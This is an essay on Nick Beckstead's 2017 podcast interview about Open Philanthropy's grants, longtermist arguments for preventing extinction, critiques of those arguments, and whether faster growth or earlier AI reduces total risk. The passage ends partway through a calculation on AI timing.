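# Nick Beckstead's 2017 interview on spending billions to prevent human extinction

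## Who was Nick Beckstead in 2017, and what had he funded?

In 2017 Nick Beckstead, a philosopher by training, was helping Open Philanthropy, a large funder in San Francisco, decide where its money should go. Robert Wiblin interviewed him that year as host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, a series of long interviews about how to do good with a career or a fortune. The interview came out on 11 October as the tenth episode. They had recorded it a month earlier at a forum for leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. Both men belonged to the movement and took much of its outlook for granted.

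Wiblin (2017) introduced *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* as a discussion of what someone with billions to give away should do with the money. Much of the answer concerns global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a disaster large enough to change the long-term course of civilisation, including extinction. In under two hours, they also discuss population ethics, economic growth, malaria, lab-grown meat, Beckstead's favourite audiobooks and the degrees he would like listeners to take. This range helps anyone judging him now, because evidence has begun to test some of his guesses about malaria and lab-grown meat, while his case about extinction depends on guesses that nobody can check for a long time.

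### From philosophy to grantmaking

Beckstead majored in mathematics and philosophy at the University of Minnesota, according to *Nick Beckstead*, a short biography from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity on whose board he sat. In 2006 he considered graduate school in philosophy, graduate school in economics, and making a lot of money to give away. He chose philosophy because he thought he might be exceptional at it, and went to Rutgers University in New Jersey to work on epistemology, the theory of knowledge and good reasoning. He grew impatient with it because his colleagues seemed mostly interested in analysing what knowledge is, which did little to help him reason better.

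Beckstead turned to ethics around 2009. He was taking a class with the philosopher Peter Singer, who pointed him to GiveWell, an evaluator of charities. A colleague sent him to the website of Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had written about how much humanity would lose by never reaching a large future. Beckstead made that argument the subject of his doctoral thesis, but he spent his spare time on Giving What We Can, a group whose members pledge donations and which then concentrated on poverty. When Wiblin asked about the mismatch, Beckstead replied that staking his life on a small probability of an enormous good had still "felt a bit crazy", and that he had not yet thoroughly vetted the claims about AI and space colonisation behind it. He also hoped that a larger effective altruism movement would reduce the risk of extinction anyway.

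Beckstead joined Open Philanthropy in 2014, after an internship at GiveWell and almost two years at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford.

### Whose money, and how much of it

Open Philanthropy advised rich donors, above all Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who give through the foundation Good Ventures. It had grown out of a partnership with GiveWell and became a separate organisation only in 2017. Beckstead did not control the money himself. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explained in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that staff investigated possible grants and recommended them, and then he and Tuna approved them.

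Open Philanthropy's recommended grants had just jumped from under $20 million in 2015 to over $100 million in 2016. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky reported well over $100 million again for 2017, plus about $90 million for charities that GiveWell had chosen. When Wiblin guessed that 10 or 15 people did all this, Beckstead said the staff was "in the 20s". Open Philanthropy was not yet giving away the billions in the episode's title, and Karnofsky expected to hold giving at about the same level for several years. The organisation changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, to reflect its work with a wider set of donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at over $1 billion, with Good Ventures still the largest source.

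Beckstead told Wiblin that he split his time mainly between biology grants and grants to build the effective altruism community. He had led the creation of both programmes, according to the biography accompanying *Nick Beckstead fireside chat 2020*. By Karnofsky's figures, science received over $30 million in 2017 and effective altruism about $7.5 million, together roughly a quarter of the giving outside GiveWell's charities.

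Beckstead worked on the AI programme for part of his week, as did Karnofsky and Helen Toner, but he did not run it. Daniel Dewey worked on it full-time. When Beckstead talks about AI in the interview, he speaks as a well-informed colleague with some involvement in the grants.

### The interviewer's ties to his guest

Early in the recording Wiblin calls Beckstead "my boss, in a sense". Beckstead was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed 80,000 Hours, where Wiblin was director of research.

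Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $1,125,000 for 80,000 Hours to hire staff, raise salaries and advertise. Good Ventures, in *80,000 Hours — General Support*, dates the award to March 2017, six months before the interview was recorded. The Centre received $2.5 million in the same month, according to Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2017)* (2017). Beckstead was the investigator on both grants, which together took up about half of that year's budget for effective altruism. Wiblin mentions the trusteeship in the interview but not the grants.

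Judging by the two accounts Open Philanthropy published, which Beckstead reviewed but did not write, the investigations were tough. Open Philanthropy called some of 80,000 Hours' documents "salesy" and thought they credited the organisation with more influence on people's careers than was reasonable. 80,000 Hours claimed roughly 1,500 career changes, weighted for importance, and Beckstead was fairly confident that at least half were meaningful and valuable. The Centre could point to $1.4 billion in donation pledges, and Open Philanthropy's low-end estimate of the donations that would not have happened otherwise was $150 million. Open Philanthropy also complained of overly aggressive marketing.

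Both accounts end with forecasts that could later be checked. Beckstead gave a 71% chance, for instance, that Giving What We Can would have between 3,500 and 5,000 members at the start of 2018. Open Philanthropy gave 80,000 Hours a further $510,000 that year, and Beckstead was again an investigator, this time with a colleague, Nicole Ross.

This makes the episode a conversation between allies, though it doesn't make Beckstead's arguments wrong. Wiblin rarely presses him hard. When Beckstead invites him to speak for people who think nobody can do much about catastrophic risks, Wiblin says he obviously disagrees with them, because he is spending his career on the opposite assumption, and then argues Beckstead's side.

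### Mosquitoes and brains

Beckstead said it was mostly too early to know how his grants had turned out. Almost all of them were less than a year and a half old, and research seldom produces obvious results in the short term. He thought he could say more in a couple of years. He said the science programme's biggest bets so far included a malaria project, a neuroscience laboratory and a company that makes meat from plants.

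The malaria project, Target Malaria, is an international collaboration on gene drives that Austin Burt leads from Imperial College London. An ordinary gene has an even chance of passing from a parent to each of its offspring. A gene drive raises those odds, so an altered trait can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers had recently demonstrated a drive that mosquitoes passed on more than 99% of the time. In principle, such a drive could make mosquitoes unable to carry malaria or greatly reduce the numbers of the main species that carry it.

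Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended this grant of $17.5 million over four years. The Gates Foundation was already paying for the laboratory work, so the new money went largely to training African scientists, preparing applications to regulators, and studying what else the mosquitoes' predators eat, in case a collapse in mosquito numbers would do ecological harm. The argument for the grant was that it could speed up the elimination of malaria, which was killing roughly 1,700 people a day in sub-Saharan Africa. Bringing elimination forward by three weeks would save some 36,000 lives, so a grant of this size could be worthwhile even if it was unlikely to succeed. Open Philanthropy guessed that it would bring elimination forward by a few months. It expected the result to be competitive with paying for bed nets, though probably no more than ten times as good. Beckstead went a little further in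 the interview, saying that the calculation favoured gene drives over nets.

He was also too hopeful about the timetable. He said someone just starting an undergraduate degree might be too late to contribute, and Wiblin added that the problem might be gone by the time they finished studying. A student who started that autumn would have graduated in about 2021. In December 2021, Open Philanthropy was still paying for feasibility studies. *UC Davis — Malaria Gene Drive Feasibility Analysis (Greg Lanzaro) (2021)* describes a $10.2 million grant towards a potential test on the islands of São Tomé and Príncipe. Gene drives were not among the biggest successes Coefficient Giving listed in March 2026. The only malaria-specific success on the list was R21, a vaccine whose late-stage trials it had supported and which is now reaching millions of children.

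The laboratory belongs to Ed Boyden, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His group developed expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that an ordinary microscope can pick out finer detail. Open Philanthropy gave the group a further $3 million in 2018, hoping it could trace how the tightly packed cells of a vertebrate brain connect, far more cheaply than existing methods allowed. The technique has spread, and MIT Media Lab's *Synthetic Neurobiology group* credits it with advances in research on kidneys, seeds, Alzheimer's disease and viruses. That is a good record for a tool, but a cheap wiring diagram of a vertebrate brain would be a much larger achievement.

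### Meat without animals

The third bet best shows how Beckstead chose among long shots, because he had turned down a rival to it. American factory farms raise more than eight billion land animals a year, a large share of them chickens. A substitute that matched meat on taste and price could spare many of these animals. It could be made from plants or from animal muscle cells grown in a vat. The second kind is called cultured, clean or in vitro meat.

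Open Philanthropy looked into cultured meat in 2015. Beckstead estimated that the work took a couple of hundred hours, and he did not claim to be an expert. Scientists assessed the biology, while he asked how valuable success would be, how long it might take, and how neglected the field was, meaning how little money and talent it already had. Cultured meat was neglected, which counted in its favor. Open Philanthropy's *Animal Product Alternatives* estimates that governments and philanthropists had spent under $6 million on it in 15 years.

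The problem was tractability, meaning how much further work would achieve. To make a cultured hamburger, a researcher takes stem cells from an animal's muscle with a needle, multiplies them in a nutrient liquid, lets them mature into muscle fibres on a scaffold, and presses the strands into a patty. The Dutch scientist Mark Post had done it in 2013 for about $325,000. The liquid usually contained serum from the blood of cow foetuses, probably at least one foetus per kilogram of meat, and nobody had a cheap replacement that worked well. The cells also grew slowly and needed sterile vessels. A scientist with tissue engineering experience told Open Philanthropy that cultured meat was "likely to be a very expensive product", and compared it to a six-pack of beer, in which the beer is the cheapest part.

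The first products would also have done little for chickens. Minced meat was the easiest kind to grow, but it made up only 1% of the American chicken market. Breasts made up 56%, and no one knew how to grow them.

Beckstead's team tried to work out the lowest cost cultured meat could reach, and could not see a way to get it low enough. Chris Somerville, a scientific adviser, later reviewed the question. Scientists with no stake in it tended to be "very, very skeptical", and Beckstead heard no convincing answer on cost from anyone else.

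Many effective altruists thought he had made a mistake. They argued that a funder of science ought to try an idea if the potential benefit is enormous and nobody can prove it won't work. Open Philanthropy's own philosophy seemed to support them. In a talk that December, transcribed as Open Philanthropy's *SF research event 2017-12-4 Open Phil half* (2018), Karnofsky said it would be fine to back ten projects with the potential of the Green Revolution and see only one succeed. And in a field that had received so little research funding, the lack of a visible route to low costs is weaker evidence than it would be elsewhere.

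Beckstead replied that a funder who wants moonshots should look for the best ones, so an idea has to be better than the other long shots the same money could fund. This seems right, and it fits with Karnofsky's portfolio, which is a guide to how many failures a funder should accept but not to which ten projects to pick. The weak point is that somebody has to rank the projects based on a few hundred hours of reading and the opinions of a few scientists, as Beckstead admitted. He was "pretty unsure" that he had made the right call, and disagreement from people he respected had perhaps made him more optimistic about cultured meat. He said that if he had a clone, the clone might investigate the question fully.

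The later evidence on cost favours him. In *Scale-Up Economics for Cultured Meat*, a full engineering analysis commissioned by Open Philanthropy, Humbird (2021) found that animal cells' slow growth and fragility limit both the size of the vessels and the density of cells inside them, and that sterile facilities and pure nutrients are expensive. He concluded that cultured meat would probably cost too much to sell as food, and that more efficient cells and a cheap feed made from plants would both be necessary, but not sufficient, for it to displace ordinary meat. His analysis is a projection, and Open Philanthropy had turned the field down before paying for it. Scientists at the Good Food Institute, a non-profit that promotes alternatives to meat, have been more hopeful about prices.

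His optimism about plant-based substitutes has fared worse. Open Philanthropy invested in Impossible Foods, a Californian company whose burger was on the menu of eleven restaurants when Open Philanthropy (2017) explained the investment. It did not disclose the terms. It thought the technical barriers were much smaller than for whole cuts of cultured meat, Somerville rated the company's founder an outstanding scientist, and staff had tasted the burger and liked it. It wanted to speed up work on other foods, mainly chicken, eggs and fish, by a few years. Impossible Foods (2017) announced that July that Open Philanthropy had also joined a $75 million funding round, alongside Bill Gates and the Singaporean investor Temasek.

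Beckstead told Wiblin that plant-based meat could become a profitable mass-market business. Six years later The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2023) reported that the alternative-meat industry "doesn't appear to be taking off". By 2026 Coefficient Giving said it had improved the lives of more than three billion farm animals, and it attributed most of that to corporate pledges to treat animals in their supply chains better.

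## Why did he put future generations first?

Beckstead thought that preventing extinction mattered even more than fighting malaria, mostly because of people who haven't been born. When Wiblin asked why anyone should worry so much about the long term, he said that if you add up the well-being of every being who might ever live, weighted by how likely each is to exist, almost all of the total lies in the distant future. Humans have been around for a couple of hundred thousand years, the Earth should stay habitable for several hundred million more, and some stars will burn for far longer than that.

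Beckstead had worked out the argument in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He starts from the claim that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years. If so, the future has an astronomically great expected value (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together). He also claims that some of our possible actions would shift the course of that future by more than a ridiculously small amount, and he counts one millionth as enough. He concludes that, from a global perspective, doing whatever is best for that course matters most. A related view, that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, later became known as longtermism.

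As a rough estimate, if 10 billion people live in each century and humanity lasts another 500 million years, there will be 5 × 10^16 future lives. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save 50 million lives in expectation, though nearly all of them are lives that would otherwise never begin.

Beckstead's own figures are higher. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of surviving for a billion years below 1%. If we last that long, he sees at least a 1% chance that our descendants will settle other stars and survive for 100 trillion years. Multiplying these gives an expected future of 10 billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is then worth 10,000 years of civilisation, a hundred times as much as making the present century go twice as well.

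The total view, on which an outcome's value is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives in it, implies this result. Beckstead tried to reach it from weaker assumptions. He divides history into long periods and assumes that a period full of good lives is better than an empty one, regardless of when it occurs or what happens in other periods. Some philosophers think that each extra period of flourishing adds less value than the one before. He asks them to imagine leaders who are about to build a defence against asteroids when they learn that a huge and happy civilisation once flourished in an unreachable part of space. If extra lives lose value as the total grows, the leaders should care less about stopping the asteroids, which seems absurd.

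Extinction is the most dramatic way for the future to go wrong, but Beckstead also included smaller lasting changes, such as shifts in values or political systems. William MacAskill, who read drafts of every chapter of Beckstead's thesis, argued in 2025 that improving the futures in which we survive may matter even more than making survival more likely.

### People who might never exist

Someone can accept the arithmetic and still deny that the lives extinction would prevent are a loss. On a person-affecting view, what counts is the well-being of people who will exist anyway, so adding happy people has little or no value.

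Beckstead used an imagined show of hands to explain to Wiblin why it can seem that nothing has gone wrong if a distant utopia never comes about. If we asked everyone who lost out to raise a hand, nobody would, because the people who would have enjoyed the utopia don't exist. But nobody would raise a hand either if we averted a distant hell, a future full of people with terrible lives, and asked who benefited. Few people would conclude that averting the hell was worthless, so the absence of hands can't prove much about the utopia.

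Many philosophers respond that the cases differ because it is bad to create a miserable person but not good to create a happy one. Beckstead's main argument is against the strict form of this asymmetry. If we count only future people, this view implies that saving the world is bad, however wonderful most of the lives would be, because the miserable lives count against it and the happy ones add nothing.

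A defender of the strict view can reply that billions of people alive now would rather not die. The thesis also includes a case that avoids this reply, in which everyone freely decides to have no children and everyone alive ends up slightly better off. On the strict view, this is an improvement. Beckstead thinks it would be terrible, but a reader who doesn't share that reaction has little reason to change their mind.

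His argument is less effective against softer views. A moderate person-affecting view gives "extra" people some weight, but less than people who exist anyway. Beckstead argues that even a weight of 1% leaves the far future very important, because so many people could live in it. That holds if the view discounts happy and miserable lives equally. But if it gives happy lives 1% weight and miserable lives full weight, the future counts as bad on balance once about one life in a hundred is as miserable as the others are happy.

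He also recommended an "underrated" paper by the philosopher Christopher Meacham, though he said he had objections to it. Meacham tries to solve the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. Many choices change who is born, so a policy can lead to worse lives without making any particular person worse off. Parfit imagined two medical programmes. One treats pregnant women for a condition that would disable their children. The other tells women to wait two months before conceiving, so that they have different, healthy children. Each prevents a thousand disabilities and they seem equally good, but only the treatment makes any child better off than that child would have been. Meacham matches people in one outcome with counterparts in another, so that a child conceived in June can stand in for one conceived in April. But he keeps the asymmetry, so he seems to deal better with Parfit's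 problem than with Beckstead's argument about extinction.

Beckstead concedes that his position has an awkward implication. A philanthropist could pay for surgery that restores sight to ten blind people, or pay couples to have ten children they wouldn't otherwise have had. On his view, paying the couples seems better, because the children would get sight and everything else that a good life offers. Hardly anyone believes that, but Beckstead judges that the rival views are harder to accept when all the cases are considered together.

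Rejecting his conclusion about extinction wouldn't necessarily mean putting the present first, either. Mogensen (2019), in *What does the future ask of us?*, points out that future suffering still counts under the asymmetry, and that the amount could be vast. Infantile Tay-Sachs disease affects one in 320,000 American newborns. If 10^16 people are still to live, the same rate would mean tens of billions of cases. A funder who holds the asymmetry can therefore agree that the far future has overwhelming importance and still spend money on reducing suffering ahead of preventing extinction.

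### Discounting and unpredictability

Beckstead had heard the next objection mostly from people influenced by economics, and never really from philosophers. Economists often reduce the weight of a benefit by a fixed percentage for every year of delay. At 1% a year, a benefit 1,000 years away keeps about 1/21,000 of its weight, so the distant future counts for almost nothing in the total.

He accepts discounting when comparing similar goods over a few decades, because money that someone has today can grow in the meantime. He rejects the idea that well-being matters less just because it comes later. His thesis borrows an example from Parfit, in which someone buries broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the earlier injury counts as over a hundred times worse, though the child suffers the same either way.

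Some economists defend the discount because of how much people would have to save without it. Mogensen describes a simple growth model in which capital earns 4% in each period and humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out. If everyone's well-being counts equally, whenever they live, people should save about 97% of what they produce. Beckstead replies that we should limit how much morality can demand of us rather than pretend that later injuries hurt less. I think he is broadly right, but his reply narrows his conclusion to what would be best and leaves open how much anyone must give up for it.

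Others say the future is too hard to predict, so we should carry on doing whatever seemed good before. Beckstead told Wiblin that this amounts to saying nobody can do anything about nuclear war, asteroids, AI or pandemics. Thousands of people working on pandemics could plausibly help the world detect an outbreak early and develop a vaccine quickly, even if one person may feel powerless. In the thesis he adds that preventing extinction is useful even if we know very little about the far future. He also lists things people have already done, such as tracking most of the large asteroids near the Earth.

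This answers someone who thinks we can do nothing, but not someone who wonders how much we can do, or whether a particular effort helps at all. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of these arguments, gives an example in *High risk, low reward*. Full safety from asteroids would require the technology to deflect them, yet some of the people most worried about extinction oppose developing it, because it could also send an asteroid towards the Earth. Beckstead found it "not hard to believe" that humanity could cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. That may be plausible, but the figure is a guess, and his comparison with helping people today depends on it.

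### If the danger never passes

In his main challenge, Thorstad grants Beckstead the total view, the equal weight of all generations and the use of expected value. If every century of civilisation has the same value, v, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in each one, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. With a risk of 20% per century, that equals the value of only four centuries.

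If this century's risk were removed altogether, humanity would be sure to get this century, and its prospects afterwards would still be worth another four centuries. The total would rise from four to five, a gain of one century's value. Removing a tenth of the risk would gain a tenth of that. These gains are the same whether r is 20% or 0.1%.

Some natural changes to the model barely help the case for reducing extinction risk. If the value of each century grows steadily, so that the tenth is ten times as good as the first, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century still gains only half of this century's value. If all centuries are equally valuable, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century forever gains five-ninths of a century's value.

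This is an odd result for people who think extinction is urgent because it is likely. If the danger is high and permanent, humanity probably doesn't have long left, so there is less to save. In related work on how societies behave, *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds that the risk of extinction makes people care less about the long term, so their incentive to prevent extinction weakens as the danger grows.

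Beckstead's enormous numbers depend on his assumption that the risk of extinction will fall. He argues in the thesis that once people live on many planets, separate disasters would have to destroy each settlement. On Earth, better surveillance or political institutions might reduce the risk. To have even a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need an average risk of no more than about one in two million per century. Thorstad makes this point in another paper, *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*. According to an online *Summary*, even a small cut in the total risk over such a long time requires an astronomical cut in the risk per century.

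Thorstad agrees that the argument could be rescued if the danger is high now but will soon drop, an idea he calls the "time of perils". Suppose the risk is 20% per century and we remove a tenth of this century's risk. If the danger lasts for two centuries, the gain is 16 centuries' value if the risk then falls to 0.1%, and 160 if it falls to 0.01%. But if the danger lasts for fifty centuries, the gain is about a tenth of one century in both cases. He compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving the weekend if the danger will be over by Monday, but if it will last all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

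Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough. New technology created most of the present danger, and later technology will be more powerful. A commenter on the forum post *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* replied that engineers routinely reduce failure rates by larger factors, for example in aircraft and rockets. I don't find the comparison very reassuring, since engineers learn from crashes, while civilisation can't learn from its own destruction. Still, Thorstad sets aside the important possibility that AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks.

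Beckstead doesn't need to be confident that the risk will fall. Suppose there is just a 1% chance that it soon falls almost to nothing. The future would then be so long that its value, even divided by a hundred, would dominate the total expected value. Thorstad's result does the most damage to someone who is sure that the danger will last. But replying this way makes the argument depend on an unlikely scenario with enormous value.

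### Long odds

Bets of that kind had bothered Beckstead since his thesis, though Wiblin didn't ask him about them. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a person on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. Next he offers 100 years, with the probability lowered by another 0.1%, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten for a tiny extra risk, so each looks like a good deal. The person makes 50,000 swaps and dies that night, holding a ticket with less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

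Beckstead and Thomas prove that we can respond in only three ways, all uncomfortable. We can be timid, and sometimes refuse a swap no matter how large the prize. We can be reckless, and give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of a vast enough prize. Or we can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

Adding up well-being without limit and choosing by expected value is reckless. In his thesis, Beckstead shows that, with a few weak assumptions, this approach leads to what he calls fanaticism, which means preferring any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, to any finite good. He imagines descendants who have become almost certain that infinite goods are impossible. If they were fanatics, they would probably keep spending nearly everything they had on looking for one and never build an excellent society.

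One can avoid this by setting a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be, but the limit has strange results of its own. Suppose a year of suffering for ten trillion people is close to the limit. A coin toss will lead to that suffering if it lands heads, or give one person an enjoyable day if it lands tails. With the limit, it would be worth raising the number of sufferers on heads to 10^80 to give that person a second enjoyable day on tails.

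Beckstead had no solution. He recommended that we keep using our inconsistent principles, but "tastefully", because nobody knows a consistent set that does better. That is candid, but a funder needs a way to tell when a long shot becomes one of the devil's tickets, and an appeal to taste doesn't provide one. Thinking about groups helps a little. Beckstead asked Wiblin to picture thousands of people working on pandemics. Their chance of jointly preventing a disaster may be quite respectable even if each person's share is minute, but the trillion-year future that follows is still improbable.

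### The case for people alive now

Carl Shulman, a researcher who also commented on the thesis, made an argument that avoids most of these disputes. On the same podcast in 2021, he argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis for people now alive already justifies far more work on preventing catastrophes. American government agencies will spend millions of dollars to save one life. At $4 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth about $1,300 trillion. If the risk of extinction is one in six, a 1% relative reduction, to 16.5%, is worth about $2.2 trillion to the United States alone.

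This argument requires the risk to be substantial and somebody to know how to reduce it, but it doesn't require the total view, a forecast for the next billion years or a future age of safety. Thorstad's result doesn't refute it, because one century is still worth a great deal.

The argument from people alive today also works better for a government than for a philanthropist. Suppose that spending $1 billion cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $125,000 each. A government should readily pay that price, but a donor who can save a life with bed nets for about $5,000 should buy the nets. The two options save the same number of lives per dollar if the $1 billion cuts the risk by one in 40,000. If the reduction is smaller, Beckstead's case depends on counting future generations, and nobody knows whether his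 grants fall above or below that threshold.

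## How did he choose among risks, and is faster progress safer?

When Wiblin asked which global catastrophic risks most needed extra people and money, Beckstead said he would go down the list and ask three questions about each: how much harm to expect from it, given how likely it is to derail civilisation; how much money and talent it already attracts; and how much useful work is left to do. He still mostly agreed with the ranking that Open Philanthropy had published a few years earlier.

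### Ranking the dangers

Alexander Berger made a first attempt at this ranking in 2014, in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*. He began by moving most natural disasters down the list. Our species is several hundred thousand years old, and if it had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, it would have had only a 4% chance of lasting 300,000. NASA had tracked 93% of the nearby asteroids big enough to cause a global catastrophe, and the chance that an untracked one would cause a catastrophe in the next century was about one in 100,000. Huge volcanic eruptions were a bigger worry, at up to 1% per century, but nobody could prevent them and forecasts were poor.

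New technologies worried Berger more, because there is little history to judge them by. Nuclear weapons could do as much damage as anything on his list, but foundations were already spending tens of millions of dollars a year to reduce that risk, and hundreds of millions on climate change. He knew of no other global catastrophic risk that received more than single-digit millions from philanthropists. He put biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological weapons) first, followed by research on geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, and then AI.

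Whether biosecurity is neglected depends on whether government spending counts. The American government spent about $5 billion on it in 2012, but Berger knew of only one American foundation working on it. He thought a donor might influence how the government used its much larger budget.

Berger and Karnofsky disagreed about AI's place on the list. Most AI researchers didn't see powerful autonomous systems as a serious danger, and Berger was inclined to defer to them, although he hadn't seen a rigorous public assessment that justified their lack of concern. Karnofsky added a note saying he found AI considerably more promising. He thought the stakes justified some work even if it had only a small chance of helping.

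By the time Open Philanthropy reviewed its priorities again in 2015, a conference on AI had produced an open letter from a wide range of experts supporting research on the risks. Elon Musk had then committed $10 million to fund that research. The letter made the cause look more important, but the money made it less neglected, and staff couldn't tell what would be left for them to fund. They kept biosecurity first and put AI in the next group, with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and some projects that would help with several risks at once. Biosecurity also seemed the best fit for a full-time specialist, and Open Philanthropy was keen to hire one.

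By 2017 AI and pandemics were joint priorities, and Beckstead believed no other foundation spent as much on either. He admitted that success is harder to judge in this work than in fighting malaria or tracking asteroids.

The method is good at ruling out risks when the evidence can be checked, as with the number of asteroids NASA has found. It helps much less with ranking the top risks, because the spreadsheet's figures for expected harm from an engineered pandemic or a future AI system reflect the beliefs of the person who entered them. Berger and Karnofsky had the same evidence but disagreed about AI. The ranking also depends on who is asking. Beckstead said he would give the American government a different list from the one he would give a young person choosing a career.

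### Plans for one future or for many

Beckstead also had to decide how specific the work should be. His thesis, quoted in the EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, distinguishes targeted interventions, which aim at particular effects on the far future, from broad ones, which rely on "unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects". An agreed plan for handling very powerful AI is targeted, because it is useful only if such AI arrives. Better forecasting is broad, because if governments and pundits had to make precise predictions and answer for their mistakes, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock recommends, they might make better decisions about all sorts of problems.

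*How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (Beckstead, 2013) offered only preliminary thoughts on which approach was better. By 2017 Beckstead had come to favour targeted work, partly because it was more neglected. Lots of people want faster economic growth, and every company that wants to succeed is in some sense working on it, but very few people were preparing for advanced AI.

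His other reason was that he had never heard a good "secret argument" against focusing on AI. He had been waiting for some time for one that better-informed people knew but had never stated publicly, and that would show AI to be less important than it seemed. Its absence is some evidence that AI was as important as it seemed, because Beckstead was well placed to hear such an argument. But people who think a worry is silly seldom write careful rebuttals of it, so a good argument could have existed without anyone writing it down. Berger had noticed in 2014 that most researchers were unconcerned but that none had properly explained why.

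The case for broad work is that we can't predict far enough ahead to do anything else. Beckstead accepted that people should work on institutions and judgement instead if they think it's impossible to plan more than five or ten years ahead for technologies that don't yet exist. Forecasts do get less accurate further into the future. A plan made for the wrong future may be useless, but a government that reasons well can respond to a danger nobody has thought of. He also found it plausible that good institutions in powerful countries matter more than any work on a particular catastrophe, and said the disagreement was a matter of degree.

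Wiblin preferred targeted work for a different reason. Tools that make everyone more productive also help people who do harm, intentionally or not, and he suspected that such people might account for more than half of human activity. Better values, wisdom and forecasting seemed safer to both men, because it is harder to see how they would backfire. Wiblin's objection therefore applies mainly to one popular kind of broad work, speeding up economic growth.

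### Does growth make us safer?

Beckstead would much rather be alive today than 200 years ago, and he credited the improvement mostly to science and technology. Wiblin agreed that life had improved, at least for humans, but pointed out that people in 1800 had no real way to drive themselves extinct. So we can't tell from past improvement whether faster progress makes a good distant future more likely.

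Beckstead divided the dangers into two kinds. Yearly risk builds up for as long as a hazardous condition lasts. Once countries have enough nuclear weapons for a devastating war, each year brings some chance of one. A world in which many people could make powerful bioweapons would be similar. Step risk comes once, when we reach a new technology. The term comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, according to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and the philosopher Toby Ord calls the same thing transition risk.

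If progress eventually makes the danger low, faster progress should reduce the total risk that builds up year by year, because we would reach that point sooner. But we would also have less time to prepare for each step. And the reduction is smaller than it seems for weapons that don't exist yet, because with faster science the period of danger from them would start sooner as well as end sooner.

Beckstead guessed that faster growth was better on balance. He was sympathetic to the economist Benjamin Friedman's argument that people in growing economies are more peaceful and more willing to sacrifice for fairness. He was also optimistic that very powerful AI, if successfully developed, would solve many of the other threats to our future. But he called this view "very debatable" and thought the case was less clear if AI might arrive within a couple of decades.

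Economists have found support for both sides, and Bostrom (2026) summarises several of their models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, faster growth can improve our chances of long-run survival even if it raises the danger at first, because we become rich sooner and can then spend heavily on safety. Charles Jones also reasons that richer people care more about staying alive, but he argues that it may be best to restrain growth or steer innovation towards saving lives.

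The economist Tyler Cowen favours growth more strongly than Beckstead does. His book *Stubborn Attachments* shares many of Beckstead's premises, including the importance of the distant future, and concludes that we should maximise the sustainable rate of economic growth. If growth continues indefinitely, a small increase in the rate makes an enormous difference. An economy growing at 2% a year becomes about seven times as large in a century, while one growing at 3% becomes about nineteen times as large.

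Beckstead expects progress to follow an S-curve instead, rising steeply and then levelling off. Faster growth would then only get us to the same good condition sooner. If the plateau lasts 100 million years, reaching it a century early adds one part in a million to its value, which is worth as much as raising our chance of reaching it by one part in a million. Where we end up therefore matters far more than how soon we get there. In his thesis, Beckstead describes this as the difference between speeding up development and changing its trajectory.

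He is surely right about the curve over such long periods. At 2% a year, the economy would grow by a factor of about 10^86 in 10,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Cowen could still reply that growth is our best way to reach the plateau safely. Beckstead suspected this was their real disagreement, because Cowen probably doubted anyone could usefully prepare for specific risks. Beckstead also said their conclusions would be similar if "sustainable" meant, above all, not destroying ourselves.

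### What if AI came a year sooner?

In a 2015 GiveWell blog post, *Differential technological development*, Beckstead had tried to estimate whether developing advanced AI sooner would raise or lower the total risk of extinction. He took his figures from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), which asked participants at a conference in Oxford to guess the chances of various disasters before 2100. The median guess was 19% for extinction from any cause and 5% for extinction caused by superintelligent AI.

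That leaves 14 percentage points for everything else. Beckstead spread them evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, which gives about 0.16 points a year. He assumed that if we develop advanced AI safely, the other risks become negligible. AI that arrives a year sooner therefore removes about 0.16 points of other risk. But with less time to prepare, AI itself may be more dangerous. The two effects cancel out if the risk from AI rises by about 0.16 points, which is 3.3% of the original 5 points.

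The same calculation works for other estimates. Divide the risk from AI by all the other risk to get a ratio. The rise in AI risk that cancels out the benefit, as a fraction of that risk, is:

years gained ÷ (85 × ratio)

With Beckstead's figures the ratio is 5 ÷ 14, or about 0.36, and one year gained gives 3.3% again.

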